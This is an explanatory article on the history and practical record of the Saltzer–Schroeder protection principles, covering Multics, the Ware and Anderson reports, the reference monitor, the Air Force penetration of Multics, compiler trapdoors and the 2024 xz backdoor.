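# The Saltzer–Schroeder Security Principles: Their Fifty-Year Record in Practice

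## The ten principles of 1975 and the kinds of evidence about them

The Saltzer–Schroeder principles are ten short rules for designing the parts of a computer system that control who may read, change or use what the system holds. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published them in September 1975. The rules take up only a few pages of their long tutorial for engineers, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). Eight form the main list. The other two come from physical security, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought these two applied to computers "only imperfectly".

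### Multics, and why a shared machine needs protection

Saltzer and Schroeder drew on their work on Multics, the Multiplexed Information and Computing Service. Multics was a time-sharing operating system, which switched one large computer among many people at terminals so quickly that each seemed to have their own machine. MIT, Bell Telephone Laboratories and General Electric began building it in 1965 under MIT professor Fernando Corbató. They meant it as the prototype of a computing utility that people would use as they use the telephone network. The first machine, according to *Multics timeline 1965-2014*, took up as much space as an average home and cost millions of dollars, which made sharing attractive. In MIT's *GE-645 Multics System, Artist's Rendition*, Saltzer put its capacity in the spring of 1970 at 35 simultaneous users. General Motors later ran a Multics installation with over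 17,000 registered users. The last site, a Canadian defence installation in Halifax, closed in October 2000.

When strangers share a computer, an intruder may be someone with a valid account. Saltzer and Schroeder sorted the possible harms into reading information without authority, changing it without authority, and stopping other people from using it, for example by damaging the computer. Isolating users from one another completely would prevent most of this, but people wanted to share programs and data. In an airline's reservation system, for example, a booking agent needs to make and cancel reservations. A boarding agent also needs to print the passenger list, which the airline may not want the booking agent to have.

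In 1975 nobody had a method for building a computer system without security flaws, and Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as a substitute. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so to prove that a system meets it, a designer must show that he has anticipated every possible threat. Testers had got into every general-purpose system they tried to break into.

### Some terms

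The kernel is the core of an operating system and divides the processor, memory and devices among the other programs. Saltzer and Schroeder called it the supervisor. In the simplest design they described, a register in the processor holds two numbers that mark off the running program's part of memory, and the hardware checks every memory reference against them. A program can change that register only while a special bit is on. The only instruction that lets an ordinary program turn the bit on also jumps to a planned entry point in the kernel, so the kernel's code always runs next. A privilege is permission to do something that the system does not allow everyone to do, such as changing this register.

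An access control list is attached to a file or other object and specifies who may use that object and how. Saltzer (1974), in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, described how this worked in practice. Every running program had an identifier that it could not forge, made up of a person, a project and a compartment, such as `Jones.Inventory.a`. The entry `*.Inventory.*  rw` on a file's list let everyone on the Inventory project read and write that file. If no entry matched, the system refused access.

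Access lists like these are normally discretionary, so a file's owner can change them at will. Under mandatory access control, the system's policy sets rules that ordinary users and programs cannot change. Saltzer and Schroeder called such controls "nondiscretionary" and worried less about disobedient staff than about borrowed software. For example, a sorting program from an outside supplier runs with its user's rights. Under purely discretionary rules, it could copy the data it sorts and add a stranger to the copy's access list.

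The trusted computing base, a later term, is all the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. In Multics it was large. Of some 2,000 program modules, Saltzer counted about 300 in the most protected area, where an error in any one could defeat the protection. He estimated 200 lines per module, or about 60,000 lines in all, too many and too intricate to audit line by line. He thought this was probably the most important weakness in the design and gave three causes: it had been cheaper to put some functions there, the team had rushed to get a first version running, and in places nobody had worked out which parts of a subsystem needed protecting.

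### How the list came together

The list shrank from nine principles to five before it grew to ten in 1975. Saltzer (1973) gave nine in a March 1973 draft, *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*. By August he had recast two as general objectives of the Multics design: letting users manage their own protection, and leaving room for schemes the designers had not foreseen. That left seven in the conference version, *Protection and Control of Information Sharing in Multics*. The journal version of July 1974 had five: permission rather than exclusion, a check on every access, no secret design, least privilege, and an interface that is easy to use.

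Two principles dropped out between August and July. One was that every designer should understand the protection objectives, and the other was simplicity, advice that Saltzer had complained in the drafts was "tiresome to hear". Omitting simplicity was odd, since in the same 1974 paper he listed those 300 modules first among Multics's weaknesses.

In October 1974, Saltzer and Schroeder circulated a draft of their tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1974), and asked colleagues to check its historical credits. The draft included simplicity again and added two principles from other researchers, separation of privilege from Roger Needham and least common mechanism from Gerald Popek, for a total of eight.

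In 1975 the evidence for the list was experience, mostly with one system, rather than experiments. Saltzer admitted that his team had put some of the principles into words only during the project. He and Schroeder wrote that the principles "serve best as warnings". They considered a violation a symptom of possible trouble, which the designer should either account for or show to be unimportant.

### The ten principles

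*Economy of mechanism* means keeping the design "as simple and small as possible." The advice suits any engineering, but it matters especially for protection because normal users don't try improper ways in, so normal use doesn't reveal a flaw that opens one. Somebody has to find the flaw by reading the code, and people can read only so much code carefully. In Saltzer and Schroeder's simplest design, the hardware that keeps users out of each other's memory also keeps them out of the kernel's, which leaves one mechanism to inspect instead of two.

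The principle of *fail-safe defaults* is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The system refuses access unless someone has explicitly granted it, an idea Saltzer and Schroeder credited to Edward Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. If a list of permitted users omits a name by mistake, that user is refused and complains, so the mistake comes to light. A name missing from a list of excluded users lets the wrong person in, and the mistake may go unnoticed. Multics made an exception by allowing a project member to shut out one colleague with an entry that gave the colleague no rights, because listing everyone else was too clumsy.

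*Complete mediation* is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." A hotel lock that reads the card each time the door opens works this way, so reception can cancel the card. In their 1974 draft, Saltzer and Schroeder credited the rule to a planning report by James Anderson, which is also the source of the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access, resists tampering and is small enough to analyse fully. In the tutorial they told designers to be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, but later in the same paper they proposed one. In their scheme, the processor consults the access list the first time a program uses a file and keeps the answer in a hidden register. As a result, removing a name from the list does not stop a program that is already running unless the system also clears the registers.

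*Open design* means that "the design should not be secret." Protection should rest on a key or password, which is easier to guard, so that outsiders can examine everything else. The engineer Paul Baran had argued this in 1964. In his 2012 review, *Security Design Principles*, the textbook author Richard Smith pointed to the Advanced Encryption Standard, a public cipher that the US National Security Agency uses for classified information. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that people used to military security agreed that a mechanism should not depend on secrecy, but still wanted to keep the design secret because they thought attackers would then need more resources and face a higher risk of detection.

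*Separation of privilege* means using a lock that needs two keys instead of one where feasible, because it is more robust and flexible. Different people or programs can hold the keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Banks use two keys for safe-deposit boxes. Smith gives the example of launch codes for the Titan nuclear missile, kept in a drawer with two separate padlocks.

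Under *least privilege*, every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident, and it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a right. The military rule of "need to know" is the same idea. On Unix systems, the `sudo` command lets a user take on an administrator's rights for one task.

Saltzer and Schroeder state the principle of *least common mechanism* as "Minimize the amount of mechanism common to more than one user". Whatever users share can carry information between them or spread a fault to all of them. Given the choice, they advised, a designer should put a new function in a library that each user can replace or ignore, rather than in the kernel. Sharing can leak information in unexpected ways. For example, a program that is barred from communicating with an outsider may still signal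 by varying how often it fetches pages of memory, if the outsider can observe the pattern.

*Psychological acceptability* requires an interface easy enough that people "routinely and automatically" apply the protection correctly. This is hard to achieve with passwords. In a study of about 300 user-chosen passwords, more than half were either short enough to guess by exhaustion or close to something like the owner's name or telephone number. Random passwords avoid these weaknesses, but people cannot remember them, so they write them down. Multics also did poorly on this principle. No single access list showed everyone who could force their way into a file, so a graduate student had to write a program to list them.

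Under the *work factor* principle, a designer should compare the effort needed to get round a protection with the resources of a likely attacker. There are 456,976 four-letter passwords. That may be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer trying a million a second gets through them all in under half a second. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that the calculation was much use beyond cases like this. Many protections can't be defeated by systematic attack, so an attacker waits for a hardware failure or looks for a programming error, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take.

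*Compromise recording* is the principle that reliable records of a breach can sometimes take the place of complete prevention. Saltzer and Schroeder's example is a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get in easily but has to wreck the cabinet, so the next user sees the damage. Break-ins to computers are less visible, and a clever attacker can repair the damage and alter the record. In their October 1974 draft, Saltzer and Schroeder described such records as "very valuable", but in the published paper they said designers rarely used the approach. Smith found that by 2012 most analysts had embraced both of the doubtful principles.

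### Two keys, or two programs

Separation of privilege, the two-key rule, is often confused with *privilege separation*, which means splitting one program into a small part with high rights and a larger part with few, so that an attacker who takes over the larger part gains little. Privilege separation applies least privilege and involves no second key, and a two-key rule does not require splitting a program.

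Some writers use "separation of privilege" in its 1975 sense, to mean relying on more than one condition, and others use it to mean splitting a system into compartments. The US non-profit MITRE keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and *CWE-654*, its entry on decisions that rest on a single factor, discourages the phrase altogether because of this confusion. The two ideas are related, since good compartments tend to put more than one obstacle in an attacker's way. But a program that makes every required check on a certificate before trusting it relies on several conditions without having any compartments.

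### One print service, ten principles

In an office where two hundred people share a computer and a printer, a background program called the print service accepts requests and sends files to the printer, so it has to read files that belong to other people. The easiest design lets it read every file on the machine. A flaw anywhere in the service, perhaps in the code that handles odd file formats, then exposes all of them.

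Under least privilege, the service would have a narrower grant, allowing it to read a file only when the owner has asked to print it, and only until printing finishes. With a fail-safe default, the service is on nobody's access list until the print command adds it. If the command fails to add it, the file doesn't print, the owner complains, and someone fixes the bug.

Designers tend to get the checking wrong. If the service checks a request only on arrival, a user can queue a harmless file of his own and replace it with a link to the payroll while it waits. The service must therefore check the requester's rights again when it opens the file. If it checks only its own rights, it will fetch the payroll for anyone whose request arrives while the payroll office is printing.

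Economy of mechanism means keeping those checks in a few hundred lines of code, separate from the much larger code that converts documents into printable dots. Open design means the office can publish the code for the checks. If the service is safe only because the location of its queue is secret, a former employee who knows the location can break its security. Separation of privilege would require both a clerk's request and a manager's approval to print cheques.

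The queue is a common mechanism, and anyone who can read it learns what colleagues are printing. Saltzer and Schroeder described a kind of queue with separate rights to add and to remove entries, so that users could put messages in without reading other people's. A private queue for each user would reduce sharing further but require more machinery, so the principle of least common mechanism conflicts here with economy of mechanism.

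The principle of psychological acceptability favours a single print command that grants access to the file and then revokes it automatically. If people had to edit an access list before every print job, many would open their files to everyone and leave them open.

The printer could hold each page until its owner types a four-digit code. Trying all 10,000 codes would take someone at the keypad up to fourteen hours at five seconds a try, but a program trying a thousand a second over the network would need at most ten seconds. These times don't apply to an attacker who finds a bug in the network software and bypasses the code, which was Saltzer and Schroeder's objection to the work factor. The service can also log who printed what, but an intruder who takes over the machine could edit a log stored on it, so the office should send a copy elsewhere.

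### Judging a principle's record

Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, so one violation in one system is weak evidence about a principle. Its fifty-year record depends on whether writers of guidance repeated it, whether a buyer required it, whether developers built it into widely used systems, and whether they kept it when it made those systems slower or less compatible with older software. The last test is the hardest to pass, because writers can repeat good advice without giving anything up.

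Planning documents and published guidance are evidence only on the first question. They show what informed people recommended and when, but not whether anyone complied. Government buying rules have more force because a supplier who ignores them loses the sale. But they bind only that government's suppliers, and a product can meet every rule and still sell badly. Expert reassessments come from people who have watched many systems fail, but there are few such people, and they have positions of their own. Smith, for example, wrote his review because the 1975 list did not match the one in his own textbook.

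A successful attack test proves that a hole existed and often shows which principle the designers had neglected, but a failed one proves only that a particular team found nothing in the time it had. A mathematical proof can cover every case, but only for the property it states, and only while its assumptions hold. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating too narrowly on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat "may lead to false confidence in the system as a whole".

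Vulnerability records, the public lists of flaws found in software, are most useful when two programs do the same job and only one follows a given principle. Even then, the counts depend on how many people use each program and how hard anyone has looked for flaws. Evidence from field use, such as which protections are on by default and which ones people turn off, bears directly on compatibility, but a protection that everyone leaves on may still stop few attacks. Adoption audits count the organisations that have put a rule into practice, sometimes from the organisations' own reports.

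The obvious way to find out how much protection slows a system is to measure it, but Saltzer could not do this for Multics. When people asked him how much performance Multics lost to its protection, as they often did, he replied that protection ran so deep in the system that nobody could turn it off for an experiment. He added that a mouse spends energy to keep its body at a constant temperature and a lizard does not, so the mouse is in a sense less efficient, but that may be the wrong comparison to make. Where engineers can switch a protection on and off, they can measure the difference, but the result applies only to the processor and kind of work they tested.

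## Planning documents: the Anderson report of 1972 and the reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) gave the US Air Force a research plan for secure computers almost three years before Saltzer and Schroeder published their tutorial, so the tutorial cannot have shaped the plan. If anything, the plan influenced the tutorial. In their 1974 draft, Saltzer and Schroeder credited complete mediation to Anderson, though in the published paper they credited it to nobody. Many of the other resemblances come from a small circle of people who had worked on the same problem since the 1960s, several of them on Multics.

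### The Air Force's problem

The Military Airlift Command carried cargo and passengers for the US armed services. Nearly all of this work was unclassified, but the command occasionally had to keep a mission secret while using the same aircraft and crews. Steven Lipner was then at MITRE, which advised the Air Force. He writes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) that the command wanted to handle both kinds of mission on one computer and let staff with no security clearance use it. Anderson noted in his second volume that the command estimated less than 1% of the system's data would be classified. The Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon had a similar need, because it wanted programmers with Secret clearances to write models that analysts would run on Top Secret data.

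No computer on the market could be trusted to keep users from material above their clearance, so the Air Force bought separate machines for separate jobs, ran classified work at night with the remote terminals disconnected, or cleared every user for the most secret material on the system. Anderson's panel estimated that these arrangements cost about $100 million a year.

The arithmetic behind the $99 million figure is loose. Anderson started from $342 million a year for staff and equipment, added $5 million for physical security, and attributed 40% of the total to the lack of secure systems. But 40% of $347 million is $139 million. The result is $99 million only if the 40% is a mark-up on what the work would have cost on secure machines, which is how the panel described it elsewhere. The 40% was itself a judgement, an average over systems whose extra costs ranged from 10% to more than 100%.

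### What the Ware report left open

The Defense Department had already sought advice in October 1967, when it set up a task force under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation, a research institute that worked for the military. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970) reported that existing technology could protect a "closed" system, where every user had a clearance and guards protected the terminals and lines, but not an "open" one with uncleared users, which the Airlift Command wanted. Nobody could verify that a large program was free of errors, manufacturers changed their systems often, and methods for certifying systems as secure were still immature.

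According to a covering memo in the Defense Science Board's 1970 printing of *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, directives at the time prohibited shared computers for this work altogether. The task force wanted the directives relaxed so that people could gain experience.

Roger Schell, the Air Force major who commissioned Anderson's study, complained that the task force offered "almost nothing by way of solutions" (quoted in MacKenzie and Pottinger, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, 1997). Anderson's panel went further and suggested that the task force's report might have done harm, because it listed criteria that were necessary but not sufficient for a secure system.

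### Six meetings in 1972

Schell had written his doctoral thesis at MIT as a member of the Multics group. When he joined the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division in 1971, his commanding officer, Colonel Edmund Gaines, pressed him to get "expert opinion" behind his ideas. This led to a panel of ten under Edward Glaser, with Anderson as his deputy, which met six times between February and September 1972. Lipner, who sat on the panel, writes that it included people from the intelligence agencies partly so that its findings would carry those agencies' implied endorsement. In its foreword, however, the panel stated that the members spoke only for themselves.

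The panel's central idea was that a user might be malicious. Until then, security staff had put a barrier round the computer and trusted everyone inside it. Once uncleared people could write programs on the same machine, one of them could attack the operating system from within. The panel found that commercial systems offered almost no defence against this, because their designers had built controls to contain accidents.

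Repairs did not help much. After one successful break-in, the owner and manufacturer of a large system made more than 250 changes, which took 10 to 15 person-years. A second team broke in again with less than one person-week of work. The panel estimated that an attack would cost under $3,000 on an ordinary system and about $8,000 on a repaired one. Rewriting selected parts might raise the cost to between $100,000 and $250,000. Only a complete redesign, at more than $10 million for each type of system, would block the attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder later called this kind of calculation the work factor, but they doubted that anyone could do it reliably for programming errors, as the panel had tried to do.

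### The reference monitor

The panel's answer was to put a single guard between programs and everything they use. It called anything that acts, such as a user or a running program, a subject, and anything it acts on, such as a file or a device, an object. A table lists which subjects may do what to which objects. The reference monitor is the idea that every attempt by a program to reach another program, a file or a device must be checked against that table. A mechanism that puts the idea into practice has to meet three requirements:

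- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

The requirements depend on one another. If a program can skip the check, it becomes part of the guard, and it too must be tamper-proof and small. Anderson showed this with GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended the check whenever the operating system ran on the user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. GCOS was therefore part of the guard, but it was neither small nor tamper-proof. With its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

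### The three requirements and the ten principles

"Always invoked" is the same requirement as complete mediation, and "small enough to analyse" is a stricter form of economy of mechanism. Saltzer and Schroeder told designers to keep the mechanism as small as possible, which any designer can claim to have done. Anderson's panel set a threshold that a system can fail, and Multics failed it because its most protected area was too big to audit. The panel still thought that Multics and machines like it offered the best starting point, because their hardware already checked references to memory.

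Tamper-proofing is not one of Saltzer and Schroeder's ten principles, but they dealt with it when they described how hardware keeps users out of the kernel's memory.

Most of the list is missing from the reference monitor, although versions of nearly all of it appear elsewhere in the two reports.

| Principle of 1975 | In the reference monitor | Elsewhere in the two reports |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Yes | Anderson: put the security functions in one or a few modules |
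| Fail-safe defaults | Implied, since the table lists what is allowed | Ware: accept no data until the user declares its classification |
| Complete mediation | Yes | Ware: check the user's clearance before opening a classified file |
| Open design | No | Ware: leave policies and procedures unclassified, but protect keys and passwords |
| Separation of privilege | No | Ware: have two people do maintenance on very sensitive systems |
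| Least privilege | No | Ware: limit the freedom of each part of the operating system |
| Least common mechanism | No | Anderson: consider giving each user a separate virtual machine |
| Psychological acceptability | No | Ware: let users declare a classification once for a whole session |
| Work factor | No | Anderson: estimate the price of an attack |
| Compromise recording | No | Ware: log every relevant transaction automatically |

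The lack of least privilege matters most in practice because a reference monitor enforces whatever the table contains, so security still depends on someone writing a good table. If the table lets a print service read every file on the machine, even a perfect monitor will allow it.

The panel spelled out that the idea also assumes the system knows who each user is, guards protect the building and the lines, and the hardware works properly. The panel thought hardware faults had little effect on security "except for a few isolated incidents".

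### Where the ideas came from

Glaser chaired the technical panel of Ware's task force, and Saltzer, Anderson and Daniel Edwards of the National Security Agency (NSA) were members. Glaser, Anderson and Edwards then served together on the 1972 panel. Gerald Popek was a lieutenant in Schell's office in the autumn of 1972, and Schell, Downey and Popek mention in their working notes that ideas in the notes had influenced Anderson's study. In the published tutorial, Saltzer and Schroeder credited two of their eight main principles to men from this circle, fail-safe defaults to Glaser and least common mechanism to Popek.

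Multics was the circle's common example. Ware's task force described the concentric rings of protection in Multics, which put the most sensitive code at the centre, as a possible guide for designers. In conference slides many years later, Schell wrote that Multics had directly stimulated the Anderson report.

The advice to keep the critical code small is older than either report. Bernard Peters of the NSA told a conference in 1967 that a system's designers should limit the code that can reach all of memory to a few well-tested units. Clark Weissman's *Security Controls in the ADEPT-50 Time-Sharing System* describes building the security controls as an isolated part of the system so that people could scrutinise them. ADEPT-50 was a prototype funded by the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in the late 1960s, and Weissman later joined Anderson's panel.

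Ware's task force also used similar wording. It wanted each part of the operating system to have "only as much freedom of the machine as it needs to do its job", which is least privilege, five years before Saltzer and Schroeder's paper. Saltzer was on the task force and may have brought the idea to the report or taken it from there, but the documents don't show which. Few outsiders could have learned it from the report, because officials classified it as Confidential, even though a notice in the Defense Science Board printing said that everything in it could be found in a well-stocked technical library. ARPA declassified the report on 10 October 1975, the month after Saltzer and Schroeder's paper appeared.

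This kind of tracing can show who had an idea first and how its wording spread. It also affects how much weight the agreement between the documents deserves. Overlapping groups of people wrote the Ware report, the Anderson report and the 1975 tutorial, so the much the same advice they give is closer to one body of expert opinion recorded three times than to three separate endorsements.

Planning documents can't show whether their advice made any computer safer. Anderson's panel promised a computer that could hold any secret and serve users of any clearance with "no risk", but nobody had yet built a system on its plan. Soon afterwards, an Air Force attack team broke into Multics, the best example the panel's members had.

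### The security kernel and Project Guardian

Schell proposed to implement the reference monitor as a security kernel. The designer puts every function that security depends on into one small core next to the hardware and leaves the rest of the operating system outside it. A flaw outside the kernel may still crash the machine or lose someone's work, but it should not let a user read a forbidden file. Anderson's definition of the kernel covered only software, but some later definitions include the hardware.

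The sources disagree about who deserves credit for the reference monitor. MacKenzie and Pottinger write that the panel took both the reference monitor and the kernel from Schell, and the abstract of his oral history, *An Interview with Roger R. Schell* (Yost, 2012), also attributes them to him. *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research* (2014), an interview by the research non-profit MIRI, states that the panel defined the reference monitor.

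The panel budgeted $8 million over six years for a prototype, or almost $30 million including supporting research. The work was meant to produce specifications for buying secure systems. Lipner, who signed the report, later found it surprising that it took no account of a commercial industry that builds for a broad market and treats the government as one customer among many. The panel assumed that the Air Force would publish its requirements and capable suppliers would build to them. Yet its members had seen the difficulty, since they wrote that existing systems were weak because most customers were commercial and manufacturers thought deliberate attacks on a computer unrealistic.

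Schell began with a commercial system, persuading the Pentagon data centre to order Multics from Honeywell with added mandatory access controls that compared each user's clearance with the classification of each file. According to Multicians, a website by the system's former developers, Honeywell made these controls part of standard Multics, and they did not slow the system if a customer left them unused. Honeywell could therefore easily include them in a commercial product, and customers could easily ignore them.

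Project Guardian, the more ambitious step, was an attempt to rebuild Multics around a security kernel. Schell raised money from the Air Force, ARPA and Honeywell, and MIT and MITRE joined the work. Honeywell was also to build a small secure computer, with its own kernel, to handle traffic between the mainframe and its terminals.

Some senior Air Force executives opposed Schell's approach because they believed industry would solve any problem worth solving. Lipner gives this as the main reason headquarters never fully funded the project. The executives had some grounds for this belief, since IBM had recently announced that it would spend $40 million on computer security over five years, five times the price of the panel's prototype. But IBM seemed to be spending the money at first on improving an existing product, and Anderson's panel had already concluded that adding security to existing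 systems would not stop a malicious user.

By 1976 the funding had collapsed and Project Guardian was over. Work on the new Multics stopped early in the design phase, so the project never tested how general a system built around a reference monitor could be or how fast it could make its checks, which the panel had called the two key questions. Steve Walker, who managed ARPA's security research, pursued the idea through smaller projects. By the late 1970s the agency was paying for at least four secure operating systems, including one on Honeywell's small computer, but government research contractors were building them, not the companies that sold ordinary computers.

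## Attack tests: the Multics break-in, the compiler trapdoor and secret designs

While Anderson's panel was still meeting, two Air Force officers were trying to break into Multics, the system its members most admired. Roger Schell, who had commissioned the panel, and Paul Karger, a second lieutenant, attacked it between March 1972 and June 1973, and their work fed into Project Guardian. In *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), they concluded that Multics was much better designed than its competitors but still not safe enough to hold classified files while uncleared users shared the system.

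The Air Force asked Honeywell to strengthen Multics for the Pentagon data centre, but Honeywell declined because it thought the system was already secure. Karger and Schell then looked for proof that it wasn't. Setting out to prove a particular conclusion would weaken most studies, but it matters less here because Honeywell's engineers could check each hole themselves.

A rumour later spread that Karger and Schell got in only because they had both worked on Multics at MIT. They denied it in their retrospective, *Thirty Years Later* (2002). They had left the Multics team months before anyone thought of the test, and they used no privileged accounts on the systems they attacked. They bought computer time like other customers and read the Multics source code, which MIT left open to all its users.

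### How they got in

Some of the flaws were in the hardware. The processor was supposed to check every memory reference, but it skipped the check when a particular instruction was used in a certain way. It also had a state called master mode, in which it made no checks. Any program that ran in master mode needed its own protection against malicious callers, and Karger and Schell found a way around that protection too. Both flaws broke complete mediation beneath all the software that relied on it.

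Another flaw was in the kernel. When a program asks the kernel for a service, it passes along the addresses of the data it wants the kernel to use. Because the kernel can access all of memory, it has to check that the program itself is allowed to access those addresses. One kernel routine, left over from a student's thesis and no longer serving a purpose, did this check incorrectly. The testers used it to make the kernel alter its own code, and then installed a tool that let them read any file on the machine. Following economy of mechanism would have prevented this attack, because the useless routine would have been deleted.

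They also copied the password file. Tom Van Vleck, who wrote the password storage code, had scrambled each password by squaring it and throwing away some of the bits. The testers could undo this by trying only a few hundred values, and at a meeting they handed Van Vleck his own password on a slip of paper.

Saltzer and Schroeder proposed a hardware fix for the kernel flaw, and Honeywell built it into its next Multics computer, the 6180. The new processor checked the addresses that programs passed to the kernel, so programmers no longer had to remember to check them in every routine. Karger and Schell still found new software flaws when they first examined the 6180, but the change had removed a whole type of mistake, which fixing flaws one at a time does not do.

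### A trapdoor that the manufacturer shipped

Karger and Schell also tested whether an attacker could get a trapdoor, a hidden way past the protection, into the product customers received. They planted one in a routine on the MIT machine where developers were preparing Multics for the 6180. It was harmless, though changing a single instruction would have made it dangerous. Honeywell shipped it with the system, and the two men confirmed that it had reached the Pentagon.

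Their published report briefly hinted at the trapdoor, but nobody found it until about a year later, when the routine returned an odd error during an intensive security audit that General Motors ran on its own Multics site.

An earlier trapdoor, which they put into the older 645 version of Multics, opened only to someone who supplied a password. Requiring a secret like this makes a trapdoor very hard to find by testing. If a trapdoor opened only to a single 64-bit number, testers who tried a billion numbers a second for a year would cover less than 0.2% of the possibilities. The work factor here favours the attacker, because the defender has to search for a number the attacker already knows.

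Karger and Schell therefore thought it useless to look for trapdoors by hiring friendly hackers, citing Florida officials who wanted students to attack a voting system. They did not object to penetration tests as such, and by 2002 Karger worked in an IBM laboratory that carried them out. A test can find holes for engineers to repair, and it can show a reluctant manufacturer that a threat is real. A Honeywell press release instead presented the test as proof of security, stating that the Air Force had found some problems in Multics, that all of them had been fixed and that the Air Force now "certified" its security. In fact the report had concluded that Multics, even with improvements, was fit only for a site where everyone already had at least a Secret clearance.

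### Erasing the evidence

At that time, Multics' audit trail was little more than the date each file had last changed, and the testers changed that date back after altering a file. Saltzer and Schroeder's doubts about compromise recording, published the following year, fit this case exactly.

By 2002 many companies were buying intrusion detection systems, which look for patterns of behaviour that suggest an attack, but Karger and Schell were sceptical of them. They had rehearsed their attacks on a duplicate Multics at an Air Force centre in Rome, New York, before using them at MIT, and they expected any professional to do the same. The system would then have only one odd event to detect, and somebody would have to respond before the intruder erased the record of it. They complained that most evaluations of these products replayed recorded attacks and never tested the product against a skilled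 opponent trying to disable it.

A reader of the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, gave a fairly good reply to this in 2007, after Schneier linked to the retrospective. The reader pointed out that Unix had long been able to send its log to a second machine. If that machine accepts only new entries, the intruder can't change old ones. This saves the record up to the break-in, though a captured machine can send false entries afterwards. Compromise recording has worked best in this form, with the log kept on a machine the attacker hasn't reached.

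### The compiler trapdoor

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the binary code that the machine runs. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply the Multics source so that the Air Force could, in principle, inspect it and compile its own copy. Compiling its own copy would remove any trapdoor that existed only in Honeywell's binary.

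Karger and Schell noticed a way round this. An attacker could alter the compiler so that it added a trapdoor whenever it compiled a certain part of Multics. Because people compile a new version of a compiler with the old one, the attacker could also make the altered compiler add the same alterations whenever it compiled itself. The attacker could then restore the compiler's original source code. Anyone who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong, but recompiling both would put the trapdoor back.

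Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made the idea famous in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He described a compiler that he had altered so that the Unix login program would accept a password he had chosen for any account. He concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He had read of the possibility in an Air Force paper on Multics but could not find it again, so he cited it as "Unknown Air Force Document". Karger and Schell sent him a copy, and he corrected the reference when a magazine reprinted the lecture.

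Thompson had done this long before the lecture. The programmer Russ Cox asked him for the code in 2023 and ran it on a simulated machine. According to Cox's *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023), the code is 99 lines plus a 20-line script, and Thompson wrote it within a year of the Air Force report. Thompson then arranged for another group at Bell Labs to take a copy of the compiler. A bug in his code made the compiler grow slightly each time it compiled itself, and the group noticed. While trying to fix this, they ended up with a clean compiler, but they never worked out what had been wrong.

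Engineers have since found better answers than writing everything yourself. One is to check the suspect compiler with a second compiler from an unrelated source, a method David Wheeler worked out in detail in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. The engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has no trapdoor, the final binary should match, bit for bit, the one it produces when it compiles itself. The second compiler may have faults as long as it does not contain the same trapdoor, so an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways.

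The comparison works only if compiling the same source twice gives an identical result, and often it doesn't, because build tools insert details such as the date. Since 2013 the Linux distribution Debian has led an effort to remove these differences. With reproducible builds, strangers can compile a program separately and compare the results. Another distribution, Guix, tackled the problem of trusting the first compiler in the chain, and in 2023 its developers built their system starting from a binary of only 357 bytes, which is small enough to check by hand.

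Few users benefit from this directly. Cox estimated in 2023 that "approximately no one" checks whether the Linux binaries they run match the published source.

### The xz backdoor

Karger and Schell predicted in 1974 that attackers would tamper with software on its way to customers. One of Schneier's readers objected in 2007 that there was no evidence of widespread attacks like this, even though anyone could offer a doctored copy of Linux on a website.

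In March 2024, an attempt to plant a trapdoor came to light in xz Utils, a set of compression programs included in most Linux systems and maintained largely by one volunteer. Someone using the name Jia Tan had sent in useful contributions for more than two years, become a co-maintainer, and released a version containing the trapdoor in February 2024. The target was OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines. OpenSSH does not need xz, but several distributions had modified it to communicate with another part of the system, and that modification loaded the xz code into the same process. This sharing, of the kind that least common mechanism warns against, exposed remote login to a trapdoor in a compression library.

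Like the one in the 645, the trapdoor opened only to someone with a secret key. A step needed to activate it was in the packaged release that distributions used but not in the project's public repository. Reproducible builds would not have helped, because everyone who compiled that package would have got the same trapdoor. Comparing the package with the repository would have shown that something was wrong, but nobody did so in time.

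Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the trapdoor because logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the bad versions had reached the stable releases of the main distributions.

People found all three of these trapdoors because the attackers made mistakes that caused an odd error in Multics, a growing file at Bell Labs and a delay in xz. More careful attackers would not have left those clues, so we can infer little from the known cases about how many others exist.

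### Was Multics really better?

In their 2002 retrospective, Karger and Schell argued that the industry had become worse at security. Their best evidence concerned buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold and overwrites whatever comes next. Buffer overflows were one of the most common ways to break into computers in 2002, but the published history of Multics flaws contained almost none.

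They credited the programming language first. Multics programmers wrote mostly in PL/I, in which a string of characters has a maximum length and the compiled program cuts off anything longer. In C, the language of Unix, a program finds the end of a string by searching for a marker, and nothing stops it from running past the space available. The Multics hardware also would not execute data as a program, so an attacker who caused an overflow could not easily run code inserted that way. The hardware also stopped any program that ran off the end of a segment, the named unit of memory in which Multics kept each file. Fail-safe defaults work the same way, in that a careless mistake leads to a refusal.

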